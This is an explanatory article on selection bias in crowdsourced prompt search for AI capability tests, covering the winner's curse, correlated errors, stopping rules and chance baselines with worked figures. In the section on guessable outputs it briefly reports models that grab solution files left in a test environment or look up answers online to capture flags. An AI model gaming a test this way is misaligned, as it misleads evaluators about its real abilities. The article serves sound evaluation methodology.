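# Selection bias when many people search for prompts that pass a capability test

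## Prompts, capability bars and what a best score can mean

Selection bias in prompt search is the tendency of the best score among many attempts to overstate how well the winning prompt works. A language model's performance depends on how a prompt is worded, so people try many wordings and keep the one that scores highest. Both good wording and luck can raise a score, and the top score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A candidate chosen for its high score tends to score lower when measured again, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

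In a hypothetical case, 100 people each write a prompt for the same model and run it once on the same 100-question test. The organisers have announced beforehand that a score of 60% will count as a sign that the model has the ability being tested. The best prompt gets 62 questions right. The organisers publish that prompt and its score, but not the other 99 scores, and declare that the model passes.

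### What the contestants vary, and why they bother

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) defines a prompt as the text that tells a model what task to perform. In other contests, people vary the whole agent set-up. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and decides its own next step. The software around it, called the scaffold, manages the calls, the tools and the text that the model sees.

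Elicitation is work done after training to get the most out of a model on a task. Besides better prompts and tools, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. When many independent people or teams do this work, as in the invented contest, it is called crowdsourced elicitation. The 60% line is a capability bar, a result chosen as the sign that a model has a capability. Each question, with its scoring rule, is a benchmark item.

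People try many prompts because a poor one can hide a model's ability. A prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do with a better one, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved results about as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would.

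Fang and colleagues asked a model to grade how specific students' study goals were in ten conversations, and compared its grades with an expert's. Agreement was 0.222 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The model was grading too generously and confusing "specific" with "measurable". After several rewrites of the prompt, agreement reached 0.894. The first score is a poor basis for judging the model, but the second may be too high, because they used the model's mistakes on those conversations to guide the rewrites. They warn in their own guide that a score on the examples that shaped a prompt comes out too high.

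### Why a test score is a noisy estimate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score then estimates the success rate on that population, with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. At 50% on 100 questions this comes to 5 percentage points. A single prompt with a true rate of 50%, written and fixed in advance, would therefore get 60 or more right about three times in a hundred. Even if the invented contest had had only one entrant, a score of 62 would carry a 95% confidence interval from about 52.5% to 71.5%, with the bar well inside it.

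*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this noise. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently on another run, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Data noise comes from the particular questions on the test, so rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce it. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds.

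When prompts compete on a shared test, an easy set of questions raises all their scores and doesn't favour any one of them. One prompt beats another partly through prediction noise and partly because its wording suits particular questions, an effect that can be surprisingly strong. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, 100 times each, opening with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". The polite version raised the success rate by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. (These are the extremes of 198 comparisons, so selection inflates them a little.) Across the whole set, the differences averaged out. A test that happened to contain more questions of the first kind would have made politeness seem to improve performance in general.

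### Four questions behind one published score

"The model passes, with 62%" could be an answer to any of these:

- (a) Did some prompt succeed at least once?
- (b) How well will the winning prompt do on new tasks?
- (c) How well does a search of this size do on average, if someone repeats it?
- (d) What does an ordinary user get?

Fang and colleagues consider several prompts with identical true performance. The measured scores still differ a little because the test is a finite sample, so whoever picks the top scorer picks the prompt that happened to do best on that sample. The winner's score is also inflated when some prompts really are better. Its measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best prompt. The truly best prompt's measured score is right on average, since nobody selected it for that score, and its true rate is at least as high as the winner's. So the winner's published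 score is, on average, too high an estimate of its future performance whenever luck can decide which prompt wins. The size of the error depends on the noise and on how many prompts were tried, including those that nobody reports.

Using the winning prompt is still reasonable, because it may well be the best one available, but it is an error to quote the 62% as a forecast. *State of What Art?* (2024), a paper on testing models with many prompts, recommends that a developer who will build one fixed prompt into one application choose the prompt with the highest score and check it on fresh samples.

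An ordinary user may be even further from 62%. If she writes her own prompt, and if the contestants were people like her, her expected result is closer to the average of the hundred scores than to the top one. *State of What Art?* accordingly proposes that a developer who wants to show how a new model handles differences in phrasing report the average over prompts. The gap between the user's expected result and 62% comes partly from the winner's luck and partly from any real advantage the winning prompt has over hers. If she copies the published prompt, she gains that advantage, at least on tasks that resemble the test, but not the luck.

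If she relies on the model, she may also need it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 families of four closely related easy questions. With four attempts at each question, the five best models were practically certain to get at least one of the sixteen answers in a family right, but their chance of getting all sixteen right averaged 85.8%. The researchers had kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the gap should be smaller for everyday questions.

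The average yield of a search is a different quantity again, and a single contest cannot pin it down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, set apart the retrospective question of which candidate looked best on the sample from the operational one: if someone reran the same search with the same budget and used its winner on fresh data, what performance should they expect? They write the second quantity as

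θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))].

Here D is the set of tasks used in the search, B is the budget, â(B; D) is the prompt that the search returns, W is a new task, and μ is the expected score of that prompt on that task. E is the average over new tasks, possible sets of search tasks, and the randomness of the search.

In the invented contest, B would be 100 people with one prompt each. Scoring the winner on new questions gives one unbiased sample of the quantity that θ averages, but doesn't show how much that quantity varies between contests. Another hundred people might have found something much better, or nothing. Measuring that variation requires several contests under the same rule, each with new contestants and new search questions, and each winner scored on questions that weren't used to choose it. An easier approximation is to draw smaller groups at random from the hundred entries, pick each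 group's winner on half the questions, and score that winner on the other half. This gives an estimate for searches smaller than the original, and it requires the 99 scores in the spreadsheet to be broken down by question.

### Score bars and single-success bars

One prompt got 62 of these 100 questions right on the day, and no number of failures can change that. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The organisers can defend a modest statement about their own 100 questions, but their bar was meant to show something about generalized accuracy.

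A score bar is a required share of correct answers over many items. Those items usually matter only as a sample, so using a score bar creates the selection problem. The level of the bar often matters too. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, recorded 1,463 runs and counted a run as a pass if its overall score reached 85%. On that basis, 31.72% of the runs passed. The share would have been 53.86% with a cutoff of 75% and 7.38% with a cutoff of 95%, although the ranking of the agents changed much less.

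Meincke and colleagues varied a different threshold, the share of 100 repeated answers to a question that had to be right before they counted GPT-4o as having answered it correctly. When they required a bare majority, the model did about 22 points better than random guessing. When they required all 100, it did about 5 points better, a difference that chance could explain. An organiser who chooses among such rules after seeing the scores is searching over rules as well as prompts.

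Under a single-success bar, by contrast, one solved problem or one break-in to a computer system is enough to show the capability. Wang notes that data noise does not matter when the aim is to solve a specific open problem, such as P versus NP, a famous question about the limits of efficient computation. Nobody proposes to generalise from that problem to a population of similar ones. If one prompt in ten thousand yields a correct proof, the problem is solved, and the 9,999 failures matter only for estimating how much the proof cost and how often to expect another.

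Some researchers define "capability" more strictly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, counts a task as feasible for a model only if the success rate exceeds a set margin, to exclude lucky guesses. This requirement suits a tool that people will use daily, but it fits poorly when one success is enough and is easy to recognise. At a success rate of 1%, 300 independent tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

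The same paper also gives the arithmetic for failures. If all 128 tries fail, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 28% chance of failing all 128 tries, so a search of that size can easily miss a rare ability.

### Outputs that a model can guess

The defence of a single success depends on the success being real. A proof that a computer program checks line by line meets this condition. So does a captured flag, provided the model got it by breaking in. A flag is a secret string that security testers hide inside a system so that an attacker can read it only after breaking in. If the string is long and random, extra tries give practically no chance of guessing it. But the International Network warns of models that find solution files left in the test environment or look up the answers online. A flag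 obtained that way doesn't show that the model has the skill being tested.

But when answers are short, repeated guessing can find the right one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, examined a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries per problem, a small model without special training in reasoning gave at least one correct answer to every problem. Far fewer random guesses would usually be enough for any one problem. If 100 people each submit one random guess from 30 equally likely answers, at least one is right about 97% of the time. Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose counting the problems on which at least a chosen share of the answers is correct. Across five harder sets of mathematics problems, the same model got at least a fifth of its answers right on 14.94% of the problems, and at least four fifths right on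 1.10%.

Lenient grading has the same effect as a small answer space. Suppose a grader, human or machine, wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. This hardly matters for a single attempt, but 100 independent bad attempts will produce at least one false success about 63% of the time, and that false success is the one that gets published. The International Network advises evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample. In a wide search for one success, the output they most need to recheck is the winning one.

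Guessing is a much smaller problem for a score bar. A hundred people guessing at random on 100 four-option questions would average 25 right, and none would come near 60. Prompts whose true rates are a little below the bar threaten the verdict in the invented contest, because they can pass through ordinary luck.

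## Why the best of many scores is too high

If enough people enter a contest, one prompt can pass by luck even when every prompt's true success rate is well below the passing score. Suppose all 100 prompts in the invented contest are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and their errors are independent, so one prompt's luck doesn't help predict another's. Neither assumption holds in a real contest, but they simplify the arithmetic. Under these assumptions, each score on 100 questions varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points.

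One such prompt has a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more right. The chance that all 100 score below 60 is (1 − 0.028)^100, or about 6%, so at least one passes about 94% of the time. With 10 prompts, the chance of at least one pass would be 25%, and with 25 prompts, slightly more than 50%. The model is the same in every case. Fang and colleagues note that the same bias arises when researchers choose between questionnaire designs.

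### The best of N equal prompts

Each prompt's error averages zero over many tests. The winner's error doesn't, because the organisers pick the winner after seeing the scores. Measure errors in units of the standard deviation s, and treat them as following a normal curve. The largest of N errors is below x only if all N are below x. This has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. The average size of the largest error is therefore

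c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the integral runs over all values of x. On average, the best score exceeds the truth by c(N) · s.

The integral has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives numerical values for c of 1.54 for 10 prompts and 2.51 for 100. The same methods give 3.24 for 1,000. With s at 5 points, the best scores would average about 57.7, 62.5 and 66.2. Using the exact distribution of right answers instead of the normal curve also gives 62.5 for 100 prompts. The organisers' winning 62 is therefore about what luck alone would produce from 100 prompts with a true rate of 50%. The same quantity is the basis for the chance baseline, which is the gain a search would show if no prompt were truly better than the starting one.

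The excess grows slowly, by less than 4 points from 100 prompts to 1,000. A common shortcut for c(N), √(2 ln N), is an upper bound. For 100 prompts it gives 3.03, which would put the excess at 15 points instead of 12.5. Chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, so the scores spread in both directions. The best and worst of 100 equal candidates differ by 5.0 standard deviations on average, according to the figures in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). Here that is 25 points, so a leaderboard running from 37 to 62 may contain no real differences.

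A second contest might not reveal the error. With 100 independent, equally good prompts, the top score has a standard deviation of only about 2 points, compared with 5 for a single prompt. New people with new questions would probably produce another winner in the low sixties, which would seem to confirm the first result. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) gives a larger example, with 2,981 candidate estimates of a quantity whose true value is zero. An estimate chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 0.100, but the highest of them averages 0.354 with a standard deviation of about 0.033. Repeated searches therefore produce similar wrong numbers, even though the chance that two searches select the same candidate is only 1 in 2,981.

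### The real and lucky parts of a lead

Prompts usually do differ. Let their true rates spread around 50% along a normal curve with standard deviation t. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and the winner's measured lead over the average prompt is c(N) · √(t² + s²). A prompt can be ahead because it is good or because it was lucky. When quality and luck both follow normal curves, each contributes to the lead in proportion to its variance, so the share that is real averages

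t² / (t² + s²).

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this share for competing rewrites of a prompt. They note that it matches the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in the offspring.

With t = 3 and s = 5, the winner of 100 has a measured lead of 14.6 points. Only 9/34 of that lead (26%) is real, or about 3.9 points. The prompt scores 64.6 but would get about 53.9 on new questions. The table gives the same calculation for other values of t, with 100 prompts and s = 5. All leads are in points over the average prompt, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

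| True spread t | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Lucky part | True lead of the truly best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 25.1 |

The winning prompt is often not the truly best one, so its score can be too high in two senses. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish bias relative to the true value of the best candidate from bias relative to the chosen candidate's own true value. When t is 3, the winning score is 10.8 points above what the winning prompt would truly get, which matters to someone who will use that prompt. It is 7.1 points above what the truly best prompt would get, which matters to someone asking how good the best prompt in the pool is. The difference of 3.7 points is how much worse the winning prompt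 is than the best one.

Real differences between candidates reduce the bias in this model. The lucky part falls from 12.5 points to 5.6 as t rises from 0 to 10. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a related result without assuming normal curves. On average, the winning score exceeds the best candidate's true score by no more than it would if all the candidates were equally good.

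Some prompt variants hardly differ in accuracy. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) appended an irrelevant "score" of 1/10, 10/10 or 100/100 to multiple-choice questions. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy under the three versions never differed by more than 1.10 points. If variants like these were compared on 100 questions, nearly all of the winner's lead would be due to luck.

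Hu and Tang directly measured how much of a winning prompt's lead is real. They had Qwen models, a family of open-weight language models, rewrite their own instructions, producing four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used in the rewriting. Then they repeatedly split those questions, chose the best rewrite in each group on a small part, and checked its lead on the rest. When they used 16 questions to choose, the lead on the remaining questions was between 1% and 51% of the lead on those 16, depending on the model and task.

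Hu and Tang's formula for normal curves missed the observed share by 6 percentage points on average, across tests of 8 to 256 questions. It overestimated the real share when a few rewrites were very bad, because those rewrites widen the spread t, which raises the estimate, but are too poor to get the top score. When Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of rewrite quality instead, the average miss fell to about 3 percentage points.

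In the invented contest, the organisers could estimate t from the variance of all 100 scores, after subtracting s². A reader who sees only the winning score of 62 can't do this.

### When errors move together

The contestants' prompts all face the same 100 questions, and many of them use similar wording, so their errors move together. Biau treats the simplest version, in which every pair of candidates has the same correlation ρ. Each candidate's error then has a part common to all and a part of its own:

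error of prompt j = s · (√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Zⱼ).

Z₀ might be the luck of drawing easy questions, which favours no prompt over another. Only the individual parts Zⱼ feed the selection, and the expected excess shrinks to

c(N) · s · √(1 − ρ).

For 100 equally good prompts, the excess falls from 12.5 points to 8.9 if ρ is 0.5, and to 4.0 if ρ is 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that at least one prompt reaches 60 drops from 94% to about 43%. The standard deviation of the top score also rises, from about 2 points to nearly 4, because an easy or hard set of questions now shifts all the prompts' scores together.

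The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce as much selection luck as the real pool. In the equal-correlation case it solves

c(N_eff) = √(1 − ρ) · c(N).

One hundred prompts with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 16 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.9 slightly fewer than three.

In real pools, some scores are more strongly correlated than others. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) deals with trading strategies that fall into separate clusters. If the strategies in each cluster are nearly identical, the expected best result grows with the number of clusters, not the number of strategies. Similarly, if 100 contestants made light edits to ten prompts they had found online, the pool would behave like about ten separate candidates.

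People also build prompts from combinations of choices, such as whether to include an example or ask for step-by-step reasoning. Biau analyses an idealised pool of every combination of p yes-or-no choices, in which two prompts' errors are more alike the more choices they share. The largest error averages √(2p/π) standard deviations. Ten choices make 1,024 prompts, and their largest error averages 2.52 standard deviations, about the same as for 100 independent prompts. A very large search can therefore inflate the best score less than its size suggests, though still far more than a search of ten prompts would.

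Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much the winning score is inflated when set-ups share questions and when they don't. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight set-ups that differed in the randomness of answers and the use of worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They drew 64 questions at random from 4,000 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and repeated the draw 20,000 times. When all eight set-ups answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the best set-up's true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When each set-up answered its own eight questions, the average excess was 18.87 points.

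Much of that gap comes from the shorter tests, since a score on eight questions is 2.8 times as noisy as one on 64. Viakhirev and colleagues also report that the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.15 points on the 64 common questions. If the errors had been the same size but independent, the largest would have averaged about 8.5. Under the equal-correlation formula, this difference implies a ρ of about 0.64, which makes the eight set-ups worth about three independent ones. In all four language-model pools they examined, every pair of set-ups had positively correlated results.

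### Effective numbers in real prompt pools

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint posted in August 2026, covers larger pools. The researchers tested prompts on three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj), and news by topic (AG News). They used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded which prompts got which items right, then resampled those results to repeat the selection with 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 items. The winner's bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items. On Subj, with 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points.

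Two methods of estimating the effective number both showed that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. The researchers' figures suggest that correlation reduces the bias, although their abstract describes it as inflating the bias beyond the independent case. With 100 items, 100 independent and equally good prompts would have a bias of up to 12.5 points, reaching that maximum at a true accuracy of 50%. The observed bias of 8.8 points would exceed the independent figure only if the prompts' true accuracy were above about 85%. Even then, positive correlation couldn't be the cause, because it lowers the expected maximum of normal errors of a given size. The researchers also found that a correction based on the full number of prompts subtracted too much.

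But 8.8 points is more than so few independent draws would produce. With 100 items, 3.5 draws give at most about 4.7 points. One of the two estimators may explain part of the mismatch. It is the participation ratio, a measure of how many separate directions the results vary in. In a pool with equal correlations it comes to

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²).

For 100 prompts with ρ = 0.5, this ratio is 3.9, but their selection luck is 8.9 points when s is 5, the same as for 16 independent prompts. The ratio is low because the shared part of the errors dominates the variation, but the individual parts still vary enough for selection to favor lucky prompts. Such a pool would come close to both of the preprint's numbers. This explanation doesn't apply to the other estimator, which works backwards from the observed selection gap, and that estimator's low value remains hard to reconcile with the result on Subj.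 The evidence supports a bias smaller than independent prompts would give, but not as small as the bias from only two or three independent prompts.

The effective number per prompt was 0.017 to 0.041 for prompts written by a language model, and 0.14 to 0.24 for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases and mutations of existing ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. If the difference is general, choosing the best prompt from a crowd of people inflates the score more than choosing the best of the same number from one model, and the crowd's prompts may also have more real variety. The comparison is only fair between groups of similar size, because the participation ratio per prompt falls as a group grows, even if the prompts are just as alike. At ρ = 0.5, it is 0.31 for a group of ten and 0.04 for a group of 100.

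The preprint also compares six ways to report the winner:

- its uncorrected score;
- a simple split of the development items;
- a correction based on the full number of prompts;
- the same correction based on the effective number;
- cross-fitting, in which different parts of the data take turns at choosing and scoring;
- a bootstrap estimate, which resamples the items.

The effective-number correction matched or beat every alternative on mean squared error. It also had less bias than the full-number correction, and its 90% intervals contained the true value more often. The full-number correction overshot by so much that it did worse than no correction. To check the resampling, the researchers applied it to a live search by EvoPromptGA, a program that breeds new prompts from high-scoring ones. The resampled data reproduced the bias they had measured in that search on all three tasks, within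 a 90% predictive band.

### How much a longer test helps

Since s shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a test of 400 questions halves the excess for equally good prompts, from 12.5 points to 6.3. Limiting entries would achieve the same reduction only if the organisers cut the field from 100 prompts to about six. The longer test also makes a lucky pass much rarer. If all 100 prompts have a true rate of 50%, the chance that any of them reaches 60% falls from 94% to about 0.4%. Prompts with a true rate of 57% or 58% could still pass by luck. The extra questions have to be new, because rerunning the old ones leaves the data noise in place.

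When prompts truly differ, a longer test also picks a better winner. With t = 3 and 100 prompts, going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the lucky part of the lead from 10.8 points to 4.0 and raises the real part from 3.9 to 5.8. Testing fewer prompts on more questions can also find a better winner with the same total number of answers. A budget of 10,000 answers covers 100 prompts on 100 questions, or 25 prompts on 400. At t = 3, the winner among 25 prompts has a real lead of 4.5 points, against 3.9 for the winner among 100, and its score overstates that lead by 3.1 points instead of 10.8. At t = 10, testing 100 prompts finds the better one, with a real lead of 22.4 points against 19.1. The pipeline-selection preprint reports a similar pattern. On tasks near their accuracy ceiling, nearly the whole budget should go into more test items, while on a task with room for improvement, wider searches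 continued to help.

De la Pena and colleagues trace how the excess builds up during a test. The leader's surplus of right answers grows with the square root of the number of questions, so half of it builds up in the first quarter of the test. In the invented contest with equal prompts, the leader after 25 questions has about 6 more right answers than its true rate would give, and its score is near 75%. After 100 questions, the leader's surplus is about 12.5 answers and its score is 62.5%. Organisers who stopped the test early because one prompt was far ahead would publish the more inflated score.

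Hu and Tang saw the effect of test length in loops that replace the current instruction whenever the best of four rewrites scores higher. For replacements made in the first round, the measured gain overstated the real one by 9.1 points with 16 test questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Their model had predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The predictions were close on average over 72 replacements but off by several points in individual settings. After up to 20 rounds on the same questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The later rounds built on earlier scores, so their bias doesn't come only from choosing once among fixed candidates.

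The normal curve predicts this excess poorly on very short tests. A prompt with a true accuracy of 95% can't score above 100%, so luck can add at most 5 points. Viakhirev and colleagues studied three pools of image and medical-data classifiers in which every candidate was more than 95% accurate. On eight-item tests, a normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. Across all their pools, the typical ratio of actual to predicted excess rose from 0.60 with a total budget of 16 items to 0.96 with 1,024.

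### Stopping at the first pass

Organisers who want a yes-or-no verdict may accept entries until one prompt passes. If the supply of entries is unlimited, a prompt is certain to pass eventually. With independent prompts that all have a true rate of 50% and a test of 100 questions, it takes 35 entries on average to get a pass.

The passing prompt scores 61.4 on average, whether it was the first entry or the ninetieth. Even when the first entry passes, the published score is 11.4 points too high on average, because the organisers would have kept going if it had scored lower. In that case N is 1 and c(N) is zero, so the formula for the best of N gives a bias of zero. The number of entries received before the stop is therefore the wrong value to use for N.

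Hu and Tang give a similar example with a single candidate. A new prompt is worse than the old one by an amount e, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of e. The measurement error averages zero over all tests. But if people adopt the new prompt only when it appears better, the error averages 1.53e among adopted prompts, so they look about 0.5e better than the old one on average.

Real differences between prompts reduce this overestimate only a little. With t = 3 and s = 5, about one entry in 19 passes. Passing entries score about 62 on average, but their average true rate is about 53%.

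Biau shows that as the test gets longer and the number of candidates grows, the reported score approaches the pass mark, however far below it the true rate is. This holds if the number of candidates grows fast enough to make a pass nearly certain. Independent contests with a 60% pass mark would then all report scores just above 60%, and they would agree because they share that pass mark. Longer tests require many more candidates. If every prompt has a true rate of 50%, organisers would need an average of 35 entries before one reached 60% on 100 questions, and more than 25,000 on 400 questions.

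## Measuring the gain from a better prompt

People who improve a prompt often report an elicitation gain instead of a bare score. This gain is the score with the improved prompt minus the score with a stated baseline, such as the prompt the search started from. If a plain starting prompt got 48 questions right in the invented contest, the organisers could announce a gain of 14 points. That number can be too large because the winner was lucky or because nobody put any work into the starting prompt.

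The baseline score can also be too low by chance. All 100 gains are measured from the same baseline of 48, so if the starting prompt happened to score 4 points below its true rate, every contestant's gain is overstated by 4 points. This error averages zero if the organisers chose the starting prompt without regard to its score. But people often begin a search because a model has just done badly, and an unusually low score tends to rise on a retest, just as a winning score tends to fall.

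### Equal effort on both sides

Suppose every prompt has a true success rate of 50% on both of two models, with independent errors. If 100 people write prompts for the first model and one person writes a prompt for the second, the first model's best score will be about 12.5 points higher on average, purely by luck. If each model gets 100 prompts, the expected difference is zero, although both best scores will still average about 12.5 points above the true rate. The same reasoning applies when comparing two prompting techniques.

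Testing the same number of prompts on each model cancels the luck only if the two pools are also equally varied. In the earlier table of 100-prompt searches, the part of the lead due to luck fell from 12.5 points for identical prompts to 5.6 for the most varied ones. Comparing winning scores would therefore bias the measured gap between the two winning prompts by about 7 points in favour of a model that hardly reacts to wording. A comparison can also get the direction of a difference wrong, so *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* judges reporting methods partly by whether they correctly show which is better, a tuned set-up or the default.

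Effort also includes the text that a model writes for each answer. In a method called Self-Refine, the model answers, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times, which takes seven calls instead of one. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared such methods with a baseline that uses the same number of tokens to generate independent answers and keeps the most common one. The tests used 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks and Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. No method reliably beat the baseline in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. Larger models may make better use of self-criticism. But a comparison with a single answer couldn't have shown whether the criticism helped, because any gain could have come from the extra tokens.

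A simple improvement to the baseline can remove most of the gain from a better prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested four models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite run from Stanford. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 64.8% with HELM's fixed prompts, which didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. An automatic optimiser that rewrites instructions and adds worked examples raised this to 69.8%. But a prompt that made the model reason before answering, with no search, scored 69.4%. Measured against that prompt, the optimiser's gain falls from 5.0 points to 0.4. For GPT-4o, the same change of baseline reduces the best prompt's gain from 4.8 points to 0.2.

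A minimal baseline is reasonable if the researchers explain what it is for. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), every search starts from "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers wanted to see how much six optimisers could improve the same prompt, and they don't claim that the results beat good hand-written prompts. But they ran each optimiser with its recommended settings, so some had larger budgets than others. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gives six optimisers the same budget, so unequal budgets can't explain why the paper's own method gained an average of 4.5 points over the starting prompt while the next best gained 2.6.

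### Comparing the best gain with chance

Even with a fair baseline, the best of many gains will usually be positive by luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculated how large that lucky gain would be in three real prompt pools. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on three yes-or-no tasks:

- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. Its eight groups are identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or a race.
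- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another. Its ten groups are genres, such as fiction or transcribed speech.
- The multilingual task asks about toxicity in English, German, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic.

A prompt's score was its balanced accuracy in the group where it did worst. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of example, such as toxic and harmless comments. Researchers use this worst-group score when they want a system to work acceptably for every group.

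Automatic optimisers supplied 25, 22 and 9 prompts for the three tasks. For each task, Marchenko and Somov added 11 one-line edits of the starting prompt that changed only how the model should treat doubtful cases, which brought the totals to 36, 33 and 20. The optimisers had worked on examples outside the test set, so luck on the test set could affect the result only when someone picked the best finished prompt by its test score.

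Marchenko and Somov estimated the noise with a paired bootstrap. A bootstrap creates a new test set by drawing examples at random from the real one, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They drew 4,000 such sets, keeping the size of each group and class fixed, and scored all the prompts on every set. The effect of an easy set therefore mostly cancels in the difference between a prompt's score and the starting prompt's. This method also preserves the correlations between prompts, so they didn't have to guess an effective number of candidates.

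From the redrawn sets, they calculated the chance baseline (the average best gain from luck alone) as follows:

1. Compute each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on the real test set.
2. On a redrawn set, compute the gains again and subtract each prompt's original gain. The remainder is noise, as if every prompt were exactly as good as the starting one.
3. Record the largest of the N remainders.
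4. Repeat this for every redrawn set. The average of the recorded values is the chance baseline. The share of them that equal or exceed the best real gain is the p-value.

Suppose prompt A gains 3 points on the real test and prompt B gains 1. On one redrawn set, A gains 2 and B gains 4. Subtracting each prompt's real gain from its redrawn gain leaves −1 for A and +3 for B, so the value to record is the larger one, 3.

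The p-value in the last step comes from the Reality Check, a test that White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, devised for economic forecasting. Its null hypothesis is that even the best candidate has no true advantage:

max E[fₖ] ≤ 0,

where fₖ is candidate k's advantage over the benchmark, E is its true average, and the maximum runs over all candidates. White tried 3,654 models for predicting daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. A test that treated the best model as the only one gave a p-value of 0.107, which some analysts would call borderline evidence. The Reality Check gave 0.367.

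White's procedure can also process one candidate at a time, which would suit a search by many people. Contestants would need to use the same redrawn test sets. Each would pass on only the best gain so far and, for each redrawn set, the largest remainder so far. White points out that researchers in different places could continue a search this way without knowing which models the others had tried. Prompt writers could likewise keep their prompts private, but the p-value would be correct only if those with poor results also took part.

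Gains below are in percentage points. The noise ceiling is the 95th percentile of the best lucky gain across the redrawn sets.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Reality Check p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
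| Best gain on the whole test | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Chance baseline on the whole test | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than luck alone would produce on average. Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. The multilingual gain has a p-value of 0.13, so luck could plausibly explain it, but the prompt may still be better.

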